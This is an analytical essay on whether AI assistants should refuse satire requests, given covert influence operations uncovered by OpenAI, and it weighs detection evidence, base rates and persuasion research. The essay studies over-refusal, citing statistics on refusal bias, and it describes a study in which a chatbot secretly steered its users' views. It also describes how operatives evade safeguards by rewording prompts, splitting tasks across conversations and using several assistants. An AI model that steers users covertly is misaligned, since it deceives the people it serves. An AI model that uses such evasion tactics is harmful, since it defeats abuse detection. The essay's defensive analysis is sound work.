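Some requests went beyond asking for a cartoon and included details that exposed the user, or at least gave ChatGPT a good reason to refuse. The plan against Takaichi included fake foreign residents. One person in the Tech and Tariffs group told ChatGPT to write material that would benefit China, and the August operatives asked it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

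A stated motive can also be ambiguous. In another February case, a user probably based in Russia asked for an article arguing that the president of Angola should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and said the purpose was to antagonise Trump's team. An American humourist might well request the same article for the same reason. Other parts of the account gave OpenAI much better evidence about this user, such as instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager.

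#### Elsewhere in the account

The strongest evidence in the June cases came from requests unrelated to drawing. The Data Center Bandwagon users asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically and manage interactions there. The work report on keeping Facebook from connecting their accounts also came from them, and the phrase "water army" came from a Tech and Tariffs user.

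Work reports turn up in many of the cases, and they are particularly good evidence because they describe the purpose of the whole project. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, noted that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and that this provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Paid operatives report to managers, and writing those reports is the sort of chore people give to an assistant.

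A single bulk order is weaker evidence, because a legitimate advertising agency might also want twenty short comments in a casual tone. The order is stronger evidence if the comments are supposed to come from twenty different people.

#### Outside the company

Other evidence appeared only after the material was online. An X account that posted a cartoon of Trump made with ChatGPT had also posted images of Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos that fake accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection. It also found that accounts from two apparently separate sets had quoted the same tweet by a stranger within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting that tweet were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

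One of the Iranian campaign's invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, was presented as an American freelance writer. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran, and X's showed that the account connected through a "West Asia android app". In the Angolan case, the articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and a Norwegian research database and found no trace of him. It had begun that investigation after a lead from Meta.

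The Decoder reported that some operatives in the 2024 cases had accidentally posted OpenAI system messages along with their text, which revealed that AI had written it.

Much of this outside evidence does not yet exist when an assistant decides whether to draw a cartoon. In the Tech and Tariffs case, the cartoons were suspicious because of the account's history.

### Signs that a dissident would share

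VPNs and Simplified Chinese helped OpenAI locate the users in the June cases, but they are weak evidence of what the users were doing. Anyone in mainland China needs a VPN to reach ChatGPT, whether they want a cartoon of Trump or help with homework. Simplified characters are the standard script there, and many people keep using them after they emigrate.

Other signs separate a dissident from the contractor much better:

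| Sign | Where it appeared | Would a dissident share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon shows Trump and leaves out Xi | The request | Sometimes, and so would many Americans |
| Use of a VPN | The account | Necessarily, if in mainland China |
| Prompts in Simplified Chinese | The account | Very often |
| Large batches of short comments | The account | Occasionally |
| Comments in the voices of invented Americans | The account | Rarely |
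| Calling one's own accounts a "water army" | The account | Hardly ever, except as a joke |
| Work reports on running fake accounts | The account | Only if they were someone else's |
| A new, pseudonymous account with few followers | Outside the company | Often |
| Many supposed strangers posting text from one batch | Outside the company | Rarely |

The instruction to leave out Xi could reflect either loyalty to Beijing or fear of it, since someone living in China may be willing to mock a foreign president but afraid to mock their own. The dissident in the opening example, who lives abroad and mocks both governments, would probably want Xi in some cartoons, but not necessarily in every one.

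Even the phrase "water army" has to be read in context. The user in OpenAI's case applied it to accounts that he or she ran, but dissidents, who are among the targets of such accounts, may also use it when asking an assistant for help with a reply. Similarly, a dissident who obtained an operative's work report might ask ChatGPT to translate it for publication. A crude filter for documents about fake accounts would catch both the dissident and the operative, so the test should be whether the user is doing the operative's work or exposing it.

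Dissidents who hide their names have reason to fear intimidation as well as insults. The February user's status reports described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and operatives in the United States posing as immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI could not verify many of the claims in the reports, but it found public activity that matched some of the online tactics they described.

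Some of those tactics turned enforcement systems against dissidents. According to the February user, operatives provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the operatives had sent the complaints, but it found in November 2025 that X had restricted his account. The user also said that some false reports included AI-made "screenshots". An AI company that acts on tips from outsiders could therefore ban the dissident on the contractor's word. A tip is a reason to look at an account, but the company would need its own evidence before closing it.

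### Limits of the evidence

Almost everything known about these requests comes from the companies that received them, and they can report only the operatives they catch. The published cases therefore don't reliably show how common such campaigns are or how often operatives leave warning signs. An operative who uploads work reports is much easier to catch than one who only asks for a cartoon, so work reports could appear in many published cases even if most operatives never uploaded one. The cases do show that such evidence can identify an operative when it is present.

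These cases also don't show how many of the people who ask for satire are operatives. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in about two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny, but that count covers only the campaigns it chose to publish. OpenAI did not say how many cartoons the Tech and Tariffs users ordered or how many other people ordered similar ones. Its reports on these cases also did not include accounts that looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless, which would be the most useful comparison for anyone worried about the dissident.

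Outsiders can check some of a case's public material, such as posts and websites, but they must rely on OpenAI's account of most of the prompts. The operatives' reports are also unreliable because operatives want to impress their superiors. The Russian group behind the Social Research Center took credit for events it had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking the group's claims of impact at face value.

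Each company sees only part of a campaign that uses several assistants. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. An operative could also get a cartoon's joke from one assistant and the drawing from another, and neither company would have a record of the finished cartoon.

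OpenAI also had a stake in the June cases. The Data Center Bandwagon campaign attacked data centres, which OpenAI needs. The X accounts from Tech and Tariffs appeared to belong to a wider network that falsely claimed hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and compared the attacks on itself to earlier Chinese campaigns against rare earth companies, such as Australia's Lynas.

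This is little reason to think that OpenAI invented the evidence. It reported that the campaigns had reached few people, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would have been tempted to leave out. But its commercial interest may have affected which cases it publicised and how much importance it gave them. It devoted a report to two campaigns with almost no audience, and people who wanted to discredit American opponents of data centres could cite that report.

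## Deciding when intent cannot be seen

OpenAI's cases show that an operative's account can contain strong evidence of what the operative is doing. But the second premise of the case for refusing requires the assistant or its company to be able to tell operatives' requests from everyone else's. A method that catches most operatives does not meet that requirement if it also catches a great many students and dissidents.

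Researchers call content dual-use when it has both legitimate and harmful uses and people choose between them only after it exists. Most research on dual-use content concerns biology and computer security, but some of the reasoning also applies to cartoons.

### Weighing use against misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, start from the observation that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

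- The **value ratio** is the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use.
- The **targetedness ratio** is the percentage of misuses that a measure catches divided by the percentage of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, multiplied by its average effect on the misuses divided by its average effect on the uses.

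The product is the harm the measure prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. If this ratio is above 1, the measure does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

Software for undressing people in photographs has almost no good use, so even a blunt ban is justified. Political satire has many good uses and probably few bad ones, so a measure against its misuse would have to be very well targeted. Anderljung and Hazell give an example of a poorly targeted measure. When they wrote, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat", because the request might break its content policy. They expected filters on image requests to produce "many more false positives than true positives".

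They generally prefer measures that come later, when more is known about what someone has made and how they are using it. They also point out that AI-generated content is of little use to an influence campaign without accounts that look authentic. The contractor, for example, would need an account that appears to belong to the father in Ohio.

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Because the email itself is ordinary and the attacker doesn't have to show the model what is behind the link, the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is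 to stop it from writing any emails.

They make a similar point about disinformation. An operative could get an accurate summary of real news even from a model that refused to write anything false, then add misleading context. The Data Center Bandwagon users did something close to this. They based comic strips on a real newspaper's reporting, and fake accounts posted the strips.

One of their exceptions is child sexual abuse material, which is wrong whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They still thought it reasonable for a model to refuse all nudes, though not all emails. So a company can sometimes justify a blanket refusal even if it can't detect intent, provided honest users lose little. Whether satire is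 more like nudes or email depends on how much honest users would lose if models refused it, not on whether models can detect intent.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right for content such as the antisemitic comments that the Tech and Tariffs users requested. The argument does not help with the cartoon, because its content is not objectionable.

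### Judging the output instead of the person

An assistant that cannot tell what someone intends can still examine the answer it is about to give. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Its earlier model, o3, had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. When the researchers asked o3 in two ways for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it fully answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, so someone could get the details by sounding like an engineer.

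The new method scores each answer during training for safety and for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores. A clearly unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer scores low. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can. For example, it may describe in general terms how car thieves work, but not give instructions that would make stealing a car much easier.

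OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. One pair differed only in safety training, while the other, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, an automated grader rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 percent of the new method's answers safe, against 87 percent for refusal training. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. The new method's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers about biological risks, 14.7 percent posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

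The controlled comparison is the better evidence about the method, and it showed a much larger gain in helpfulness than in safety. That is still a good result, because the method made the model more useful without making it noticeably more dangerous. But the prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, and OpenAI did not report results for political influence.

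### Satire has no dangerous detail

The method works best when an answer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more detailed. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests how models handle risky computer security tasks. In one set of tasks, the Chinese model DeepSeek exploited a software flaw 15 times out of 27. When the testers also gave it a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, it succeeded 26 times. An assistant could therefore explain the flaw to a worried system administrator but withhold the proof of concept. *CyberDualEval* also checks whether refusals become more common as a task gets closer to a usable weapon, though it does not prescribe where a model should start refusing.

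A cartoon of a president sinking in a sea of tariffs contains no such detail. Making the drawing vaguer or the joke weaker would give both the student and the contractor a worse cartoon without making it any safer. A constructive refusal would not help the student much either. *ALTSTEER* (2026), one of several projects that build on this line of research, keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards explanations and alternatives. That may be useful to someone who asked about a dangerous chemical, but it would leave the student without a cartoon for the newspaper.

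Judging the output works for satire that deceives people about facts. An assistant can leave out an invented quotation that readers might believe, or draw a caricature instead of a realistic fake photograph, and still keep the joke. It can't remove deception about who is behind the satire this way, because that deception isn't in the drawing. If the assistant judges only the output, the contractor's cartoon is as acceptable as the student's, and the assistant should draw it.

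A more detailed scheme from computer security leads to much the same answer. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) ask experts to ignore a request's stated purpose and rate five things: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The paper treats rarity as a weak sign of bad intent and notes that refusing a rare request inconveniences few people. Cartoons about tariffs are common and require no secret expertise, so a similar scheme for politics would give an assistant little reason to refuse one.

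Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating requests one at a time can miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. A covert influence operation is easy to split this way. An operative can ask for the cartoon in one conversation, a life story for the father in Ohio in another, and code for posting to several accounts in a third. Only someone who looks at all three can see the connection.

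### A thousand people sending the same message

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a statement of how the company wants its model to think and behave, suggests that the model handle uncertainty by imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message, for instance 1,000 different users, and choosing the best response to all of them. The model's choices are "more like policies than individual choices", because it will give similar answers to many people.

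Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. If a thousand people asked this, most would probably be curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find, and an answer would give the few with bad intentions little help. Anthropic concludes that it is probably fine to say which chemicals people shouldn't mix and why, but that the model should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such a gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, while others are harmless or useful enough that it should help even if most senders have bad intentions.

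The exercise suits the cartoon request because it makes the assistant consider the student and the dissident who might have sent it. It also shows why wording matters, since the thousand people who ask for a cartoon about tariffs are probably very different from the thousand who also ask for twenty admiring comments from invented Americans.

The weakness of this exercise is that the model has to guess how many of the thousand people are operatives. If it guesses 200, it will probably refuse, and if it guesses one, it will probably help. The exercise provides no way to tell which guess is closer to the truth, so someone at the company would have to supply an estimate of the base rate.

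### How many flags would be right

Even a good classifier may not spare a company this guesswork, because a classifier's usefulness also depends on the base rate, as some invented figures show.

Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests for satire, of which 1,000 come from operatives. A classifier catches 90 percent of the operatives' requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 900 requests from operatives and 99,990 from other people, so fewer than 1 percent of the requests it flags come from operatives.

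Although the classifier sounds accurate, operatives are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. Catching every operative would hardly help, because it would add only 100 correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

The results change a great deal with the number of operatives, as this table shows for the same classifier:

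| Operatives' requests among 10 million | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |

The accuracy assumed for the invented classifier is also rather generous. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Recognising operatives is a different task, but a classifier with those error rates would flag 260 of the 1,000 operatives' requests and about 900,000 of the others.

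### When refusing does more good than harm

An AI assistant can be justified in refusing flagged requests even if most of them are harmless, provided the possible harm is severe enough. Airport security staff search many harmless bags for the same reason.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged request comes from an operative, and *H* the harm that the operative would do with the assistant's help. Let *u* be the share of that harm that a refusal prevents, and *C* the cost of wrongly refusing someone else. On average, a refusal prevents *p* × *u* × *H* of harm and costs honest people (1 − *p*) × *C*. The assistant should therefore refuse only if

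*p* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives *u* × *H* > *C* × (1 − *p*)/*p*, where (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of honest senders for each operative among the flagged requests. With the invented figures, that number is 99,990 divided by 900, or about 111. Refusing one operative must therefore prevent more than about 111 times the harm that refusing one honest sender causes. Anderljung and Hazell's two ratios give the same threshold with the same figures.

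Without a classifier, the assistant would have to refuse all 10 million requests to stop the 1,000, and the threshold would be 9,999. The classifier lowers the threshold greatly, but 111 is still high, particularly since *u* is probably below 1. If the contractor could get half the benefit of the cartoon from another model, *H* itself would have to be more than 222 times *C*. Refusing one cartoon also does little to hinder a campaign that has hundreds of others.

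The student and the contractor can both ask another assistant, so if this makes *C* tiny, it makes *u* small as well. Refusal looks best where honest people have good alternatives and operatives do not. That might be true of laboratory supplies, which a known scientist can order through a university. It is hard to see why it would be true of cartoons, especially since the contractor is paid to keep trying and the student may give up.

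The size of *H* for a typical campaign is a separate question from detection. But on these figures, someone who wants the assistant to refuse has to show that the harm is more than a hundred times worse than a wrong refusal.

### Adding evidence from the account

The threshold falls quickly when the company has better evidence. The usual way to combine evidence is to start with the odds before seeing any of it and multiply them by each sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is among operatives than among everyone else.

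Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 10 million requests comes from a different account. The starting odds that an account belongs to an operative are then 1 to 9,999. Now suppose the company sees three signs, again with invented frequencies:

| Sign | Operatives who show it | Others who show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders short comments in bulk | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Has them written in many different people's voices | 50% | 1% | 50 |
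| Asks for code to post from several accounts | 30% | 1% | 30 |

Multiplying 20, 50 and 30 gives 30,000, which makes the odds 30,000 to 9,999, or about 3 to 1, that the account belongs to an operative. Refusing is now justified if it would prevent at least a third as much harm as a wrong refusal would do. No single sign would have been enough, since even the strongest, with a ratio of 50, would leave the odds at about 1 to 200.

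#### When the signs go together

That multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, so that an honest person who shows one sign is no more likely than other honest people to show the next. If the signs are independent, about 90 operatives and 30 other people would show all three, which gives the odds of 3 to 1.

But the signs probably aren't independent. A social media agency may order comments in bulk, write them in the voices of different kinds of customer and post to many clients' accounts, all as part of the same job. Suppose 5,000 of the honest accounts belong to people who do such work and show all three signs. That fits the percentages in the table, since 1 percent of the honest accounts is almost 100,000. The 90 operatives are now among more than 5,000 honest people, so the odds that an account with all three signs belongs to an operative are about 1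 to 56. If the company had treated the signs as independent, it would have concluded that such an account probably belonged to an operative, when it almost certainly belonged to an honest person.

The signs may also go together among operatives, which would make the evidence stronger. But even if all 300 operatives who asked for posting code also showed the other two signs, the odds would be only about 1 to 17. The safest approach is for the company to have people review a sample of the accounts that show all three signs and estimate how many are honest, rather than multiply the separate ratios.

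One very rare sign can be better than several common ones. If 10 percent of operatives uploaded work reports about their own fake accounts and only one honest person in a million uploaded anything similar, such uploads would be 100,000 times as common among operatives. The odds that an uploader was an operative would be about 10 to 1. The company would find 100 operatives and about 10 other people, perhaps including a dissident translating a leaked report. It would miss the other 900 operatives but have a manageable number of accounts to check.

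#### What the company can do with it

The AI Snake Oil essay argues that reviewing an account is easier than judging a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an analyst can sometimes wait for the campaign to appear online and use it as evidence of intent. Anderljung and Hazell similarly suggest that companies look for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material and then investigate them or limit their access.

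Closing an account hurts its holder much more than refusing a cartoon does, so *C* is larger. It also prevents more harm, because the operative can no longer use the account for anything else. At odds of 3 to 1, one closed account in four would belong to an honest person, which seems too many for an automatic ban. The same odds would easily justify having someone read the account's history first.

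This kind of review also affects privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) warns against giving a model extensive access to personal information to judge people's intentions. That would break the security principle of giving a system only the access its job requires, and create new ways for personal data to leak. A company can avoid part of this problem by having a small team examine flagged accounts instead of giving the assistant every user's history.

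The second premise is therefore false for a cartoon request with no other context, but true for some accounts. The company can act against those accounts without making the assistant suspicious of satire.

### Adaptation, lies and rare disasters

#### Operatives adapt

Any published sign will become less useful as operatives learn to avoid it. The Data Center Bandwagon users were already trying to get around Facebook's checks, and OpenAI reported that their plans included backup accounts.

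Adaptation especially weakens a classifier that evaluates single requests, because rewording a request takes seconds. If operatives learned to get 80 percent of their requests past the invented classifier, it would catch only 200 of their requests but still flag 99,990 from honest users. The threshold would rise from 111 to about 500, and honest users, who have no reason to study the classifier, would keep getting refused.

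Avoiding account-level signs takes more work. An operative who stops using the assistant for work reports has to write them without its help, and one who spreads the work over many accounts has to maintain those accounts. Operatives who adapt in these ways weaken account-level enforcement too, but they also make their campaign slower and harder to run.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping the details of detection secret, just as authorities don't announce where every speed camera is. Secrecy would help against operatives, but a user whose account a company closed by mistake would find it hard to challenge the decision without knowing what signs it was based on. The company could reduce this problem by publishing what conduct it forbids but not how it detects that conduct.

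#### A stated purpose is easy to fake

If operatives claim to be students as often as honest people do, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the assistant's estimate of the user's intent. Giving more help to people who make the claim would mostly penalise honest people who did not think to explain themselves.

Linder and colleagues found that leading models are sensitive to such claims anyway. They gave three models two requests for the same actions with different opening words, and all three refused one and complied with the other. Suspicious vocabulary can also lead models to refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. Models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without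 them. The difference persisted even when users said explicitly that they had permission.

An admission of bad intent is more credible than an excuse, because an honest person rarely has a reason to pretend to be an operative. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when someone states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Anthropic takes the same view of someone who asks how to whittle a knife so they can kill their sister. So an assistant can give weight to an instruction to hide that the writers are Russian, even if it gives little to a claim to be a student.

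Anthropic adds that a person who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. That is a fair way to assign blame and a reason not to treat the assistant as an accomplice. But shifting the blame does not reduce the harm, so *H* stays the same.

#### Rare harms may be very large

The most serious objection to the arithmetic is that an average may hide a catastrophe. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Likewise, most influence campaigns may fail while one tips a close election or starts a riot.

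The rule can account for this because *H* is an average that includes rare disasters. Suppose that one operative's cartoon in a million led to a disaster a billion times worse than a wrong refusal. That would add 1,000 times *C* to the average harm. If refusals prevented all of that harm, the total would be far above the threshold of 111, and the assistant should refuse flagged requests. If they prevented only a tenth of it, the total would be 100 times *C*, just below the threshold. The decision would therefore depend on numbers that nobody knows, including how much of the harm refusals prevent.

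*AI as Normal Technology* argues that calculations like this are a poor basis for policy on AI risks. An insurer can base probabilities on past car accidents, but most AI disasters have no comparable record, and estimates of their likelihood often differ by orders of magnitude. This criticism applies to any precise value of *H*, including one that favours drawing the cartoon. It does not apply to the comparison between false positives and correct flags, because a company could measure both by reviewing a sample of its own traffic.

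Very rarely, an honest cartoon might also help expose a corrupt official or encourage people to resist a dictator. The classifier flags about 111 honest requests for every one from an operative, so if these benefits were as large as the disasters, they could be about 111 times rarer per request and still balance them. Counting only the rare disasters would bias the decision towards refusing.

The objection is much stronger for biological weapons, where a detailed answer could help someone kill a great many people and few honest users need the most dangerous details. A company can reasonably refuse over a one-in-a-million chance of that, even without knowing the exact probability. A cartoon would have to do its damage by persuading people, who can see thousands of other cartoons and make up their own minds. It might contribute to a disaster, but someone who wants to refuse satire for that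 reason should be able to explain how, and why the campaign could not have done the same with a different cartoon.

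## How much an assistant adds to a propaganda campaign

The third premise of the case for refusing is that an assistant's help adds real harm. This is true only if the assistant provides marginal uplift, either by writing better material than the campaign would otherwise have used or by letting the campaign publish more, spend less or reach more people, so showing that AI can write effective propaganda is not enough.

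### Persuasive text

The first good evidence on quality concerns GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now many generations out of date. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six short articles, each on a different topic, from covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, and had it write three new articles. Each respondent read one article on each of two topics and nothing on the other four, then said how far they agreed with all six main points. One point was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the Mexican border.

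| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of those on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 points compared with reading nothing. The campaigns' own writers did about four points better, so using GPT-3 would have made the propaganda slightly less persuasive unless a person improved the prompt or threw out the failures. The last row slightly overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the "best" article was the one that had persuaded the most respondents, and a propagandist could not identify it without first testing the articles on readers.

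Later models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 in which some Americans watched a short campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others discussed the issue with one of four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by an average of 20.3. An earlier study in a similar setting, using an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. However, some of the chatbots' advantage may have come from the format, since the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and the video lasted a minute at most.

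Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compared how much AI-written messages and conversations with AI change people's opinions. Their experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41 percent more. A message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 52 percent more.

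The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to appeal to people's moral values. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

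These results do not transfer directly to a one-panel cartoon, which has room for perhaps one or two claims and no way to answer a reader's objections. The drawing of a president sinking in his own tariffs contains the claim that the tariffs are hurting him, but no evidence for it. The 200-word message is a closer comparison, though even that can hold several arguments. The same caution applies to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found sizable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions, but again after conversations.

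#### When nobody has to pay attention

Researchers who run survey experiments pay people to read or discuss the material, which a propagandist usually cannot do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

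The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

Part of the reason was that 40 percent of the first group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to bring it up. But the estimated effect on people who did encounter the chatbot's argument was only 0.068. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention during a conversation about something else has a much weaker effect than a sustained discussion.

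That test involved a chatbot that secretly tries to influence its own users, which is different from a stranger's post on X. But the contractor's cartoon faces similar obstacles. People have to come across it while doing something else, and most will look at it for only a few seconds.

### Jokes and memes

AI can write decent jokes. In Kim and Chilton's *AI Humor Generation* (2025), young fans of humour rated meme captions from a model equipped with specific humour skills almost as highly as top-rated human captions. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), raters found memes made by AI alone funnier and more creative, on average, than those made by people with or without AI's help.

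An assistant may help a foreign operative more than an American comedian, because the operative has to be funny in a second language, for readers who grew up in a different culture. Goldstein and colleagues noticed typing and grammatical errors in the original propaganda, and only about half of respondents thought it was well written. An assistant can easily fix such problems.

But a funnier cartoon is not necessarily more persuasive. Young (2008), in *The Privileged Role of the Late-Night Joke*, gave people either late-night political jokes or unfunny versions of the same material and had them list their thoughts. Those who read the jokes examined the arguments less critically, partly because they dismissed the jokes as not meant seriously. A propagandist may therefore face less counterargument when using humor, but people who dismiss a joke may also not see it as a reason to change their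 minds.

The effect of satire may change with time. When American undergraduates read a routine adapted from Chris Rock's comedy, they discounted it more than a serious version and were no more persuaded by it at first. A week later the comic version had gained influence, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. One explanation is that people remember the point after they forget that it came from a joke. An experiment that measures opinions immediately could therefore underestimate satire's influence.

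Experiments on memes have mostly found small effects. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite one experiment in which memes about the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau had only marginal effects, and others that found little change over a longer period, with some backlash among strong partisans. They also cite research that found memes persuasive during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of these studies tested an AI-made cartoon posted by someone pretending to be American, but they give little reason to expect such a cartoon to change many minds.

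### Volume and cost

AI's clearest benefit to a real campaign was that it could publish more. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On about 20 September, they began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News. Some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, including one about favouring Republicans and portraying Democrats negatively.

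The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its more active period before the switch. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

They also found that individual articles covered a wider mix of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of the result, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly over several topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This doesn't show that the site as a whole became more varied, but the site did draw on a wider range of sources. Articles about crime and guns also became more common, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine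 and Israel.

Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main points. The older set was slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible. The campaign had therefore increased its output without any obvious loss of quality.

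The study cannot prove that AI caused the increase, since the site's managers may have hired more people or changed their plans at the same time. It also compares AI with copying and pasting, which already took almost no effort. AI may have helped more by disguising where the articles came from. A web search could easily reveal that an old article came from RT, but the rewritten ones had original wording. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper. DC Weekly owed its success to carefully crafted false stories, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media.

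An assistant could also save a campaign money on wages by doing some of the work of paid writers and cartoonists. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the campaign could spend the savings on fake accounts and websites that look convincing.

How much a campaign gains from free content depends on how much of its budget would otherwise go on content. A Rybar user discussed with ChatGPT a plan for a campaign in Africa that would have cost up to $600,000 a year. The user's plans included networks of local agents and large public events, which a chatbot cannot supply. If a campaign spent 2 percent of its budget on cartoons, getting them free would save only that 2 percent.

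#### Harm without persuasion

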